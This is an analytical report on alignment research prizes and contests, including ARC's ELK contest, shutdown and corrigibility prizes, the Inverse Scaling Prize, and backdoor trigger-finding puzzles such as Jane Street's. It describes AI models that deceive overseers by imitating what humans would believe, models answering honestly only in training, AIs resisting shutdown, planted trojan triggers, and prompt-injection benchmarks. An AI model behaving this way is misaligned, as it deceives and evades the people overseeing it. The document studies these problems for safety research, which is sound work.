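| Reward answers that help a second AI | 16 | The answers can contain a code |
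| Penalise the reporter for using many parts of the predictor | 6 | Working out what a person will believe may require fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | 3 | A stronger predictor may use a new way of representing the world, and imitating a person may be the easiest way to deal with it |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | 2 | The shortest summary may describe what a person would believe |
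| Require continuous answers | 1 | A small change inside the predictor can represent a large change in the world |
| Change the predictor's state to fit a different answer, then check that the other answers still make sense | 1 | The reporter can detect the artificial change and imitate what a person would expect |

The number and quality of the submissions surprised ARC's researchers, and several entries contained ideas, tricks or counterexamples new to them. But they had already considered most of the approaches, and wrote that they had "underestimated how much convergence there would be".

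An approach that fails in ARC's worst case may still be useful. ARC wasn't sure that its counterexample to compression was computationally feasible, and thought that compression did seem to make it harder for a dishonest reporter to succeed. Training a series of reporters resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers, that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest as it improves. One participant objected to the worst-case standard because it ruled out approaches that might help in practice, and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduced the chance of a dishonest AI. Under that standard, some of the winning entries might have counted as progress, but ARC would have had to estimate probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

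### Why so many people had the same idea

This convergence weakens the argument that many independent tries make success likely. ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into 16 approaches, and the entries within each approach usually failed for the same or similar reasons. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, counting each approach as one try lowers the chance of at least one solution from 86% to about 15%, or to about 30% if the remaining 20 or so entries were all different from one another.

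These chances are invented for illustration, but the entries did overlap. The overlap might mean that there are only a few natural ideas about ELK, in which case inviting more people wouldn't help much. At least three other explanations are possible, and an organiser could address each of them.

The entrants had all learned about the problem from the same long report, which explained ARC's terms and gave worked examples of proposals and counterexamples. In the rules, ARC also said that better data probably wouldn't be enough and that it was most interested in methods that used the model's internal structure. This advice saved entrants from the known mistakes that John Wentworth says most newcomers repeat, but it also directed them towards the kinds of method ARC had already been exploring.

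The entrants also talked to each other. ARC and Karnofsky advertised the contest on forums for people already interested in alignment and effective altruism. A participant who had recently moved to Berkeley recalled weekend retreats about ELK and people comparing proposals over lunch and dinner. These discussions helped newcomers learn, but the same participant accepted that they may have reduced independent thinking.

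The prizes also gave people little reason to be original. An entry could win $5,000 with an idea ARC had already considered, as long as it survived the listed counterexamples. Someone who wanted the money, or a job at ARC, could reasonably choose to develop a familiar idea instead of risking an unusual one.

The contest therefore provides little evidence about what would have happened if ARC had put the problem to cryptographers, linguists and auditors who had never read an alignment forum. It does show that an open invitation isn't enough to attract many different approaches, much as Conjecture found when it recruited for Refine.

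The judges may also have seen more similarity than there was. An entrant who had received an honourable mention argued in the online discussion of the results that ARC's counterexample didn't apply to one of his proposals. The proposal was to train a model to predict the predictor's internal state *z* from a question *Q* and an answer *A*, and then to choose the answer that best explained the state it had observed:

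P(*A* | *Q*, *z*) ∝ P(*A* | *Q*) × P(*z* | *Q*, *A*)

The proposer hoped that going directly from the word "diamond" to a state containing a diamond would be simpler for the model than considering every situation in which a person would believe there was one. An ARC researcher first replied that the proposal belonged with those that help a second AI. After several exchanges, he realised that he had been looking at a different submission from the same person. He then agreed that this one seemed more promising than the proposals that hidden codes defeat, and suggested another counterexample, which he hadn't worked out formally.

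This is a single case, and the proposal probably did have a flaw. But the case fits Piezunka and Dahlander's finding that reviewers with many suggestions to read tend to rely on what they already know. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It assumed it had made mistakes but didn't have time to correct them.

### The work behind an entry

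Karnofsky spent roughly 20 to 30 hours on the problem and submitted proposals that would have earned $15,000 if he had been eligible. He had almost no formal technical education, had never written machine learning code, and had learned about neural networks partly from an introductory online guide. After the first 10 to 15 hours of reading, thinking and getting feedback from ARC, he didn't think he was on track for a prize.

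Karnofsky was an outsider only in that he lacked technical training. He had talked about AI safety for years, including with Christiano, and had commented on ARC's report before it came out. Supporters of open contests could still cite his case as proof that people without technical training can contribute, but his entries belonged to the two most common approaches in the table, and he wasn't excited about them as progress on alignment. He said he had achieved his real goal of understanding the report well enough to find fault with it.

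An ARC employee suggested, as a rough standard, that someone with a degree in mathematics or computer science but no background in alignment might be a good fit for the field if they could produce a decent proposal in about 30 hours, including reading time. Many existing alignment researchers would probably need less than an hour. Familiarity with the field evidently made the task much faster, but a capable newcomer could catch up in a week or so because ARC had set a small, well-explained task within a much larger problem.

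The first round gives a rough idea of how much work the contest attracted. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people submitted 30 proposals, and eight of them shared $70,000. If the ratio of people to proposals stayed the same throughout the contest, about 164 people entered. At 25 hours each, they would have spent about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work, and ARC would have paid about $67 an hour. That is far below the $570 an hour that Rethink Priorities' estimates imply for a $100 million prize. However, the 25-hour figure is based on Karnofsky, who may not have been typical, and the calculation leaves out everyone who tried but submitted nothing.

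Judging also took time that ARC could have spent on research. If each of the 197 proposals took 1.4 hours to assess, the figure Erich Grunewald guessed for Open Philanthropy's contest, the total was about 276 hours, or nearly seven weeks' work for one person. ARC had two researchers, who also had to answer questions and write up the counterexamples.

Some entrants who didn't win thought their time was well spent. One said they went down "blind alleys" but also learned some basics of modern machine learning. Another had two rough ideas that ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered, and posted them under *Prizes for ELK proposals* so that ARC could explain why they didn't qualify.

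### Who the winners were

In its two announcements, ARC listed 34 people whose proposals won or would have won a prize, including Karnofsky and one anonymous person. It didn't describe their backgrounds, so the results don't show how many were new to alignment.

At least eight of them were not:

- Karnofsky and Carl Shulman had discussed the ELK report with its authors before publication.
- Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell had already proposed approaches to the problem, for which ARC gave them retroactive prizes.
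- Victoria Krakovna and Vikrant Varma, who entered as a team with Kumar, worked with him on alignment at DeepMind.
- Abram Demski was a researcher at MIRI.
- Jacob Hilton had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The true number is at least eight and probably higher. Some of the other winners may have been complete newcomers, but the contest can't count as a victory for outsiders without evidence of who those winners were.

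Hilton comes closest to the outsider that supporters of open contests hope for. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* says he trained in pure mathematics and has a doctorate in set theory. But he had moved into AI before he joined ARC, so he was no longer an outsider when he won. He later became ARC's executive director and is now its vice-president of research.

Hilton is also the only winner among the five full-time researchers on the Alignment Research Center's current staff list, so the contest seems to have had a modest long-term effect on ARC's own hiring. Hilton might have joined without it, and other winners may have worked at ARC and left, or found alignment jobs elsewhere. ARC has also found people from other disciplines without a contest. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit at the invitation of Mike Winer, a physics postdoc who is now on the staff list.

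The contest may have done more for the field as a whole. The participant who remembered the retreats had persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on ELK together. The friend stayed, learned technical AI safety and became a research resident at Anthropic. The participant thought the contest had probably sped this up considerably, but couldn't say whether the friend would have moved anyway. The participant also guessed that at least 100 people, and possibly more than 500, engaged with ELK. A survey of entrants a few years later could have shown how many stayed in the field.

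### What became of the problem

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to either make significant progress on ELK or clearly understand why it was hard by the end of 2022. Soon after the contest, Xu wrote that ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't found a fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of a complete, worst-case solution at perhaps one in three.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next published a paper on the "presumption of independence", which was more abstract than the contest entries. The presumption is that two things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. If half of all inputs activate one part of a model and a tenth activate another, the first estimate is that 5% activate both. Evidence of a connection would change that estimate. ARC wanted a general method for reasoning this way about systems too complicated for an exact proof, and called this open problem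 central to its approach to ELK.

Most of the prize-winning entries tried to find a penalty that would make honesty the easier option for a model. ARC instead began looking for a way to explain why a model behaves as it does. An ARC researcher may have taken something from the entries. However, a forum moderator who later highlighted ARC's continuing work on the problem knew of no entry that had seemed both new and very promising.

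By 2025 ARC had a reputation as one of the most theoretical organisations in AI safety, and MATS describes ARC's subject as the theoretical foundations of mechanistic interpretability. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, after a period advising governments and AI developers. He wants ARC to explain a neural network's behaviour in training, use the explanations to predict its behaviour in new situations, and use those predictions to train it better. Such an explanation might reveal that a model answers truthfully only when it believes it is in training. This is close to the original diamond problem, where a reporter answers correctly only when its owners can check the answer.

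Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of this kind exist, but less likely than not that finding them will be practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

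## Alignment prizes judged by expert panels

ARC could at least reject an ELK proposal by describing a world in which it would fail. Most other prizes for conceptual alignment research have had no such test, so experts read the entries and decide which ones amount to progress.

### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev launched the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017 with money from Paul Christiano. The three reported in *From Announcement* that the first round drew over 40 entries in two months, "much more than we dared to hope for". They paid out $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000.

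The enthusiasm didn't last. The table uses Sempere's figures for each round, and the last column shows the prize money per entry.

| Round | Entries | Winners | Prize money | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

Sempere gives the total as $50,000, but the four rounds add up to $60,000.

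The organisers ended the prize after the fourth round and explained why in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019) and the discussion below it. One reader objected that the number of entries should level off, because each person who drops out improves the odds for everyone else. People kept leaving even though the odds did improve and the average payout per entry rose more than fivefold.

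One organiser thought the contest's novelty had worn off. He doubted that anyone would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was a stronger incentive, but a contest with fewer entries also has less prestige. He expected ten times the prize money to attract mostly bad entries. He stopped mainly because a project that wasn't growing was no fun to run, and he thought the organisers' time was worth more than the prize money.

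Readers had other explanations. One reader thought that about 30 people had tried early on and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they thought they could write. Another lost interest because the money seemed to go to people who would have done the work anyway.

A third reader thought this was no reason to stop. If good alignment research takes many months, a new prize will at first reward work that already exists. It can change what people do only once they trust it to continue, which might take more than a year. The AI Alignment Prize lasted about 14 months, so it didn't test this theory. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons, but a reader who later looked for the article couldn't find it.

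### Who had time to win

Another reader went through the awards and found no winner with a full-time project outside alignment. The winners either worked on alignment or had enough financial support to concentrate on it. The reader, who had a full-time job, estimated that a competitive entry would take about a month.

One winner, Alexander Turner, replied that he was an exception. During the third round he was researching the computational design of molecules and finishing his coursework. In his spare time he developed "whitelisting", which allows an AI to make only approved kinds of change to its surroundings, so that it doesn't, for example, break a vase on the way to its goal. He spent perhaps 5 to 10 hours a week on it for a few months, though the central idea came within the first hour. The researcher Abram Demski then pointed out that such an AI might be "clingy" and stop other people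 from changing things too. Turner had expected this problem to take all summer, but he found an answer in about five hours and spent another eight writing it up.

Turner won again in the fourth round. He later completed a doctorate on the risks of AI systems that seek power and became an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind. He is the prize's clearest example of a newcomer who did well and stayed in the field. But he had developed whitelisting for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, so he was already trying to enter the field independently of the prize.

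There is better evidence that the prize changed what Vanessa Kosoy wrote. She won $7,500 in the third round for an essay setting out her research agenda, which Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised for explaining why she worked on the problems she did. Kosoy usually avoided publishing anything without substantial theorems, and she said that without the prize she would probably have written the essay much later or not at all. She already worked on alignment, though, so in her case the prize didn't bring in an outsider.

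The other winners of the fourth round also knew the field. Demski and Scott Garrabrant shared $7,500 for a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about, a subject they were already studying at MIRI. Wei Dai and Ryan Carey each received $2,500. Carey's entry was about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He was still working on this in 2023. In a comment on the results of a later contest, *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023), he announced a conference paper arguing that corrigibility isn't quite enough to guarantee safety.

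After Turner described his experience, one of the organisers changed his mind about prizes for the best work. He decided that the money would do more good bringing people into the field, and that beginners need gradual rewards instead of a single high-stakes competition. He suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Others replied that the field was short of mentors and paying senior researchers to mentor would take them away from research. Kosoy offered about four hours a week and asked how she could let newcomers know.

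### The AI Alignment Awards

The next large essay contest was designed for beginners. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* told people who had never done alignment research that they were its "main target audience". The organisers wanted to find promising researchers and publicise two problems, as well as make progress on them:

- **Goal misgeneralisation.** An AI remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend.
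- **The shutdown problem.** An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards.

Entrants submitted about 500 words and could attach supporting material. The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000, but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000.

According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, the contest received 118 entries by its 2023 deadline. Seven won final prizes totaling $61,000, the largest of which was $16,000. A few other entries received $1,000 each.

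An early version of the rules gave half the marks for explaining how an idea addressed the problem or advanced the field, a quarter for understanding the problem, and a quarter for describing the idea's limitations. Judges could award all these marks without deciding whether the idea would work. This is a sensible way to look for talent, and some of the results reflect that aim. John Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that Thane Ruthenis's proposal on goal misgeneralisation "isn't particularly promising", as Ruthenis himself recognised. It still won $11,000, and Wentworth praised Ruthenis's unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem.

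Maximilian Snyder's entry, which also won $11,000, was easier to check. Snyder considered an AI that should do its job well without caring whether people shut it down, and proposed two reasonable conditions. If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the AI should prefer the one with the higher expected value. And if one action is better than another both when a shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the AI should prefer it, however the actions affect the chance of a shutdown. Snyder proved that no AI can always meet both conditions without having circular preferences. Four actions with these invented values are enough to show it:

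| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The condition about equal chances makes the AI prefer A to B and C to D. But B is better than C, and D is better than A, whether or not a shutdown happens. The AI therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A.

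Anyone can verify this in a few minutes, but deciding whether it matters takes judgement. Nate Soares, who judged the entry and had co-written an early paper on the problem, expected the entry to be useful for analysing proposed solutions.

### A philosopher's answer to the shutdown problem

The $16,000 prize went to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher. He proved two theorems which together imply that, under certain conditions, a more useful AI will more often try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. He then looked for a condition that developers could safely violate, and chose the assumption that an AI can rank any two outcomes or regard them as exactly equal.

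Suppose an AI is indifferent between a shutdown at noon and one at 1 p.m. If someone adds a small bonus to the later shutdown, the AI will prefer that one and have a reason to delay. Thornley wanted the AI to have a "preferential gap", meaning that it has no preference between the two times and a small bonus doesn't create one. It would then have no reason to put effort into changing the shutdown time. To train this, he suggested putting the AI in the same situation many times and rewarding it for choosing earlier and later shutdowns about equally often.

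Soares called the entry "a great start" but wanted it to be shorter and to say more about the consequences of giving up standard assumptions. Thornley later published the theorems in a philosophy journal. He and several colleagues also used a version of the training method on simple agents in small simulated worlds, where it worked as intended. These agents were much simpler than a capable AI system, but most contest entries receive less follow-up work than this.

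Thornley is probably the best example from these panel-judged prizes of someone from another discipline whose idea led to further research. Philosophers had studied preferential gaps long before anyone applied them to AI, and Soares's paper had already described the problem precisely enough for a decision theorist to recognise it. The crystallographer who solved InnoCentive's toxicology problem had similar advantages. It isn't clear whether the contest drew Thornley to the shutdown problem or rewarded work he would have done anyway.

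Another prize went to work that plainly didn't depend on the contest. Ethan Perez and three colleagues at Anthropic won $6,000 for using language models to write 154 sets of test questions about models' behaviour. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Perez was an adviser to the contest, so the organisers divided the money among the other three.

Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to support the shutdown contest, which paid $39,000 in final prizes. If the organisers spent the whole grant on the contest, these prizes made up about half its cost.

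### Whether outsiders trust the judges

Commenters on *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* worried more about the judging panel than about the contest problems. One skimmed the four judges' publications and found only one first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference. He expected machine learning researchers to conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find one senior researcher in their field to take it seriously.

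The AI researcher Sam Bowman agreed. He thought the judging would probably be fair and might reward good work, but that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community would together look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. He thought the damage to the field's reputation could offset much of the benefit.

The organisers replied that they had picked the judges for their knowledge of these two problems, which few people had studied in depth. They would have preferred a more diverse panel and exact criteria, but didn't think anyone had defined the problems well enough for exact criteria. They also weren't mainly trying to attract established researchers. The first critic was unconvinced and guessed that more than 60% of the people in his laboratory would react as he had described.

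Another commenter, who had worked on corrigibility for years, associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat more modest proposals. He considered the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved, pointing to several papers with mathematical proofs, and thought the remaining problem was getting developers to use the methods. He offered to join the panel. A panel of people who shared his view might have given less money to theorems about why the problem is hard.

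Some organisers accept that their results depend on the panel. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a larger contest for essays on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that he could "easily imagine a different panel of judges reasonably selecting a different set of winners".

### One judge and no entries

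*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 for the year, about half of it for retroactive prizes. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who manages the fund without pay, chooses the recipients himself instead of using a panel. Researchers don't apply for the prizes, but anyone can suggest work for Harms to consider. Besides the usual case for paying after the work is done, Harms argues that such prizes spare researchers from writing grant applications.

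The first corrigibility prizes, in July, totaled $27,000. Harms (2026) announced another $48,000 on 30 September in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*. Together, the two rounds awarded about two dozen researchers, in roughly a dozen teams, an average of about $3,100 each. Harms warned that the awards reflected "only my single perspective" and that people shouldn't read much into the exact sums. Nobody currently at MIRI can win, to avoid conflicts of interest.

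Harms deliberately passed over some of the field's best-known thinkers, including Yudkowsky, Christiano, Soares, Wentworth and Wei Dai, in favour of active researchers who hadn't yet "made it". This choice spreads the money more widely but doesn't necessarily send it to outsiders. A retroactive prize can go only to people who have already produced work on the subject, and they have usually spent some time in the field.

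Rubi Hudson, for example, received $14,000 for work that Harms considered perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, though not a huge leap. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts from the fact that an AI will usually achieve less of its present goal if people change that goal. Hudson's method has the AI predict how much reward each action would bring if it could block any change without penalty. The AI then receives the predicted reward even when it accepts a change, so it gains nothing by resisting. Hudson is not a beginner. He was at the University of Toronto when he wrote the paper and now runs a group that works on alignment.

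The case also shows a strength and a weakness of judging by one expert. The International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field, listed *Corrigibility Transformation* as a poster in 2026, so reviewers with no connection to the fund also thought it worth presenting. But Harms, who specialises in corrigibility, had missed the paper when it first came out.

### How consistent is an expert?

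Harms also awards grants and kept an unusually detailed account of how reliable those decisions were. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026) compares Harms's ratings with those of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Harms first rated each application as very promising, promising or not promising. Claude then rated 93 of them using a draft of Harms's guidelines.

They gave the same rating in 73% of cases. Harms found this less impressive than it sounds, and joked that a rock with "Not Promising" written on it would have agreed more often, because about 75% of the applications were poor. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of accidental agreement:

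*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If both positive ratings count as approval, Harms and Claude agreed in about 79% of cases. Harms approved roughly 25% of the applications and Claude 23%, so they would have agreed by chance about 64% of the time. That gives a kappa of about 0.4.

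Harms and Claude mostly agreed about which applications to reject. But Claude also rejected more than two in five of those Harms had rated as promising or better, and after reading its reasons, Harms accepted its verdict in most of these cases. Including cases where Claude was more favourable, about one in eight of all Harms's decisions changed after a second look. A contest whose judges read each entry only once may therefore make quite a few decisions that those judges would reverse.

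These figures come from grant applications, and finished papers may be easier to judge. Claude also worked from Harms's guidelines and could sometimes see Harms's reply to an applicant. Two human experts with different views on alignment might agree less.

The comparison took about 13 hours, though Harms was often doing other work at the same time. Some of the effort in judging now goes into spotting AI-written applications. Harms counts obvious AI writing against an applicant, but regrets that this makes it harder to fund outsiders who may be brilliant but don't know how to write a convincing proposal. Quoting Harms's own theory of corrigibility can also arouse suspicion, because an AI system may have told the applicant what the judge likes to hear. Delaney warned that applicants would try to guess judges' preferences in this way in contests with expert judges.

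### What the money bought

The table compares the three prizes. None of the organisers reported the total time spent judging, so the estimates use Erich Grunewald's guess of 1.4 hours per entry for a different contest. These estimates would be too low if several judges read every entry.

| Prize | Entries | Awards | Average award | Judging time | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 99 | 17 | About $3,500 | Unknown, perhaps 140 hours | Turner and Carey continued related research |
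| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7, plus a few of $1,000 | About $8,700 | Unknown, perhaps 165 hours | Thornley published his theorems and tested a training method |
| Corrigibility Research Fund prizes, to September 2026 | None required | About 12 teams | About $6,300 per team | Unknown | Too early to tell |

The cost of getting research that wouldn't otherwise exist depends on how many winning entries a prize caused, which the average award doesn't show. Each entry the AI Alignment Prize caused cost about $7,000 if it caused half of the winning entries, or $60,000 if it caused only Kosoy's essay. Nobody appears to have surveyed the entrants, so the true figure could be anywhere in between. These figures also leave out whatever the losing entrants learned. One person who entered the AI Alignment Awards without winning said it had been worthwhile because it forced them to read more about the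 problem.

The Corrigibility Research Fund's grants look more promising for recruitment than its prizes. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* reports that Harms funded eight of over 100 applications, for a total of $132,000. Hudson's group received $20,000, but many of the other recipients were new to alignment, including a physician with experience of palliative care, the founder of a robotics company, an undergraduate, and an economist working with a philosophy graduate. Harms had turned down early drafts from several successful applicants, who came back with much better ideas.

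Harms sees bringing in outsiders as one of the fund's main purposes and accepts that many of them may not produce much. Two of the eight first got in touch after hearing Harms on a podcast, one of them in March, before the fund existed.

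## Alignment contests and bounties with a checkable answer

An entrant with a correct proof or a high score doesn't have to persuade a panel of judges. If outsiders do badly in judged contests because experts overlook unfamiliar work, they should do better when a computer or a short proof can show whether an entry succeeds. Several alignment contests since 2022 have checked entries at least partly this way. Newcomers did well in some of them, usually on a much simpler problem than the one that motivated the contest.

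### Tasks that larger models do worse

Language models generally improve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 to 2023 asked the public to find exceptions. Under the rules described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), entrants had to submit at least 300 examples of a task, evidence that larger versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 did worse on it, and an argument that the failure mattered. The organisers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. OpenAI gave entrants credits to run its models.

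The organisers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so an entrant couldn't win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They had to check the answers too, because larger models would almost certainly do worse on a task with its right and wrong answers swapped. Crowd workers agreed with the winning entrants' answers on at least 98% of the examples they checked.

One winning task, Memo Trap by Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu, asks for a quote ending in the word "heavy" that begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder". If *p*ₕ and *p*_f are the probabilities it gives to the two endings, its loss on this example is

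−ln( *p*ₕ / (*p*ₕ + *p*_f) )

Suppose a small model barely knows the proverb and gives "fonder" and "heavy" a probability of 2% each. Its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. A larger model that knows the proverb well might give "fonder" 80% and "heavy" 1%, for a loss of ln 81, or 4.39. These invented numbers illustrate how getting better at predicting ordinary text can make a model worse at following an instruction. In most of the model families tested, accuracy on Memo Trap fell as the models grew, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

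The contest received 99 submissions over two rounds, some of them improved versions of earlier ones, and at least 17 volunteers helped review them. Eleven won third prizes, worth $55,000 in total, and nobody won a second prize or the grand prize. McKenzie and colleagues explain that many of the tasks didn't demonstrate real-world consequences well enough. A computer could measure whether larger models did worse, but the second and grand prizes still depended on people's opinions about what mattered.

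*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on a later model family, Google's PaLM, whose largest version took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance still fell steadily on only four tasks, while it fell and then recovered on six and rose throughout on one. Adding one worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on those four. However, on several tasks the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest.

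Hindsight Neglect, a task submitted by an anonymous entrant, showed the sharpest recovery. It tests whether a model can judge if a bet was a good decision when the outcome went against the odds. In one example, someone has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The expected result is 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5, a loss of $46.70, so taking the bet was a mistake. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further fall.

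Researchers have used the results. OpenAI reported GPT-4's score on Hindsight Neglect, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) builds on the contest with tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. One winning entry also anticipated a lasting security problem, in which models obey instructions hidden in text they are only supposed to process.

The organisers made the 17 winners co-authors of their paper. At least one winner, Tomasz Korbak, knew two of the organisers and wrote another 2023 paper with them. But entrants needed to be good at spotting language models' weaknesses more than they needed to know alignment theory, so the contest was open to outsiders in practice as well as in its rules.

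Developers train models to predict text because what they want is difficult to specify. The winning tasks are small, clear cases in which predicting text well doesn't produce what developers want. Finding such cases is useful, but it is much easier than building a model for which none exist, so the winners didn't solve a hard alignment problem.

### Benchmarks and planted triggers

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, also ran SafeBench, a contest that offered $250,000 for new benchmarks that measure AI safety. Judges chose the winners, so only the winning benchmarks produce an objective score. Two of them, Cybench and AgentDojo, have been used in practice. Cybench tests models on computer security exercises, and AgentDojo tests whether AI agents resist instructions planted in their data. Researchers mainly at Stanford and ETH Zurich built them, so these winners were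 outsiders to alignment only in their discipline, if at all. The US AI Safety Institute was already using both benchmarks before the contest closed in early 2025, which suggests the prize rewarded their success more than it caused it.

The center's trojan detection contests came closer to a hard alignment problem. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model receives a particular trigger. Entrants in the 2023 contest got a language model and a list of the outputs its triggers produced, and had to work out the triggers. The leading teams found text that produced the right outputs, but it was rarely the trigger the organisers had planted. The best score for matching the planted triggers was about 0.16 out of 1, roughly what random sentences of a similar kind would score.

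Contests to find failures in deployed AI systems can also suit newcomers. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the second-place winner calls the contest beginner-friendly.

### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel launched the $50,000 trigger-finding contest that Delaney considers a good use of prizes. Jane Street had modified three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, so that each behaved normally until it received a certain kind of input. Entrants could download the models or use an online service to prompt them and inspect their internal activity. The contest also included a much smaller warm-up model.

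The table gives Jane Street's official results, as reported by tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

| Model | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting grid for the Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours | Works out the next state of the grid | 3 |
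| Models 2 and 3 | Not fully identified | Not fully identified | 0 |

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how an astrophysicist and self-described beginner found the Game of Life trigger. The author heard about the contest on Patel's podcast and spent most of its last month trying prompts and comparing the models' internal activity, without success. On the final day, the author compared Model 1's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 and listed the text fragments that the changes responded to most strongly. Many contained the letter O or a full stop. Google's Gemini suggested what the pattern might be, and when the author entered a small grid of Os and dots, the model returned the grid's next state.

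The author had read many research papers and found most of them unhelpful, and thought a physicist's habit of plotting data and testing small hypotheses worked better. This is a good example of an outsider succeeding with a method from another field. But the method relied on comparison with the original model, and the author wondered whether anyone could have found the trigger without that model. The method also failed on the other two models.

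Other entrants found convincing patterns that weren't the answer. tushard found that a few harmless-looking phrases repeatedly made Model 1 write less secure password-checking code, while very similar phrases didn't. These phrases had nothing to do with the official trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes three separate methods that pointed to the same odd behaviour in Model 3. Control experiments made zxsimon and a friend more confident, though they still had doubts. The trigger they proposed for Model 1 doesn't match the official one. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) reported solving all three models, but the official results contradict this.

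These mistakes may be the contest's most useful result for alignment. Someone examining an ordinary model has no known answer to check against, and could easily report a strange but unimportant behaviour as the model's hidden purpose. A contest with a known answer can measure how often people make this mistake.

Insiders have done better on a similar task, but they had more information. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. Jane Street's entrants had the models' weights but not the training data, so their poor results on Models 2 and 3 don't show that specialists would have done better.

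A puzzle with a known answer can be expensive to make. According to zxsimon, Jane Street apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time to train the triggers. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $40,000, nearly as much as the prizes. But a known answer saves money on judging, because checking a proposed trigger takes seconds.

### Smaller puzzles, and what they are for

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, set a cheaper puzzle in 2023. He trained a small network to label images of handwritten digits according to a secret rule, and challenged interpretability researchers to work out the rule from the network. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it during a hackathon. Heimersheim was doing a doctorate in astronomy, but both had already started working on AI safety, and both later worked at Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn co-founded. Their background in astrophysics fits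 John Wentworth's hope that physicists would do well in alignment, but two people are a tiny sample, and Wentworth had much less tidy problems in mind.

Puzzles like these are a good way to find skilled people. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes an earlier puzzle that a university student solved. The firm writes there that anyone who can solve it has "a decent chance" of fitting in at the company. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, has used a puzzle about a model that represents eight features, one of them in an unusual way. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* asks entrants to identify the unusual feature, explain how the model represents it, and then train a model with an even stranger representation. The first task has one right answer, but someone has to judge the other two. The top prize was $1,000, a small amount for a company to pay to find out that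 a stranger can do this work.

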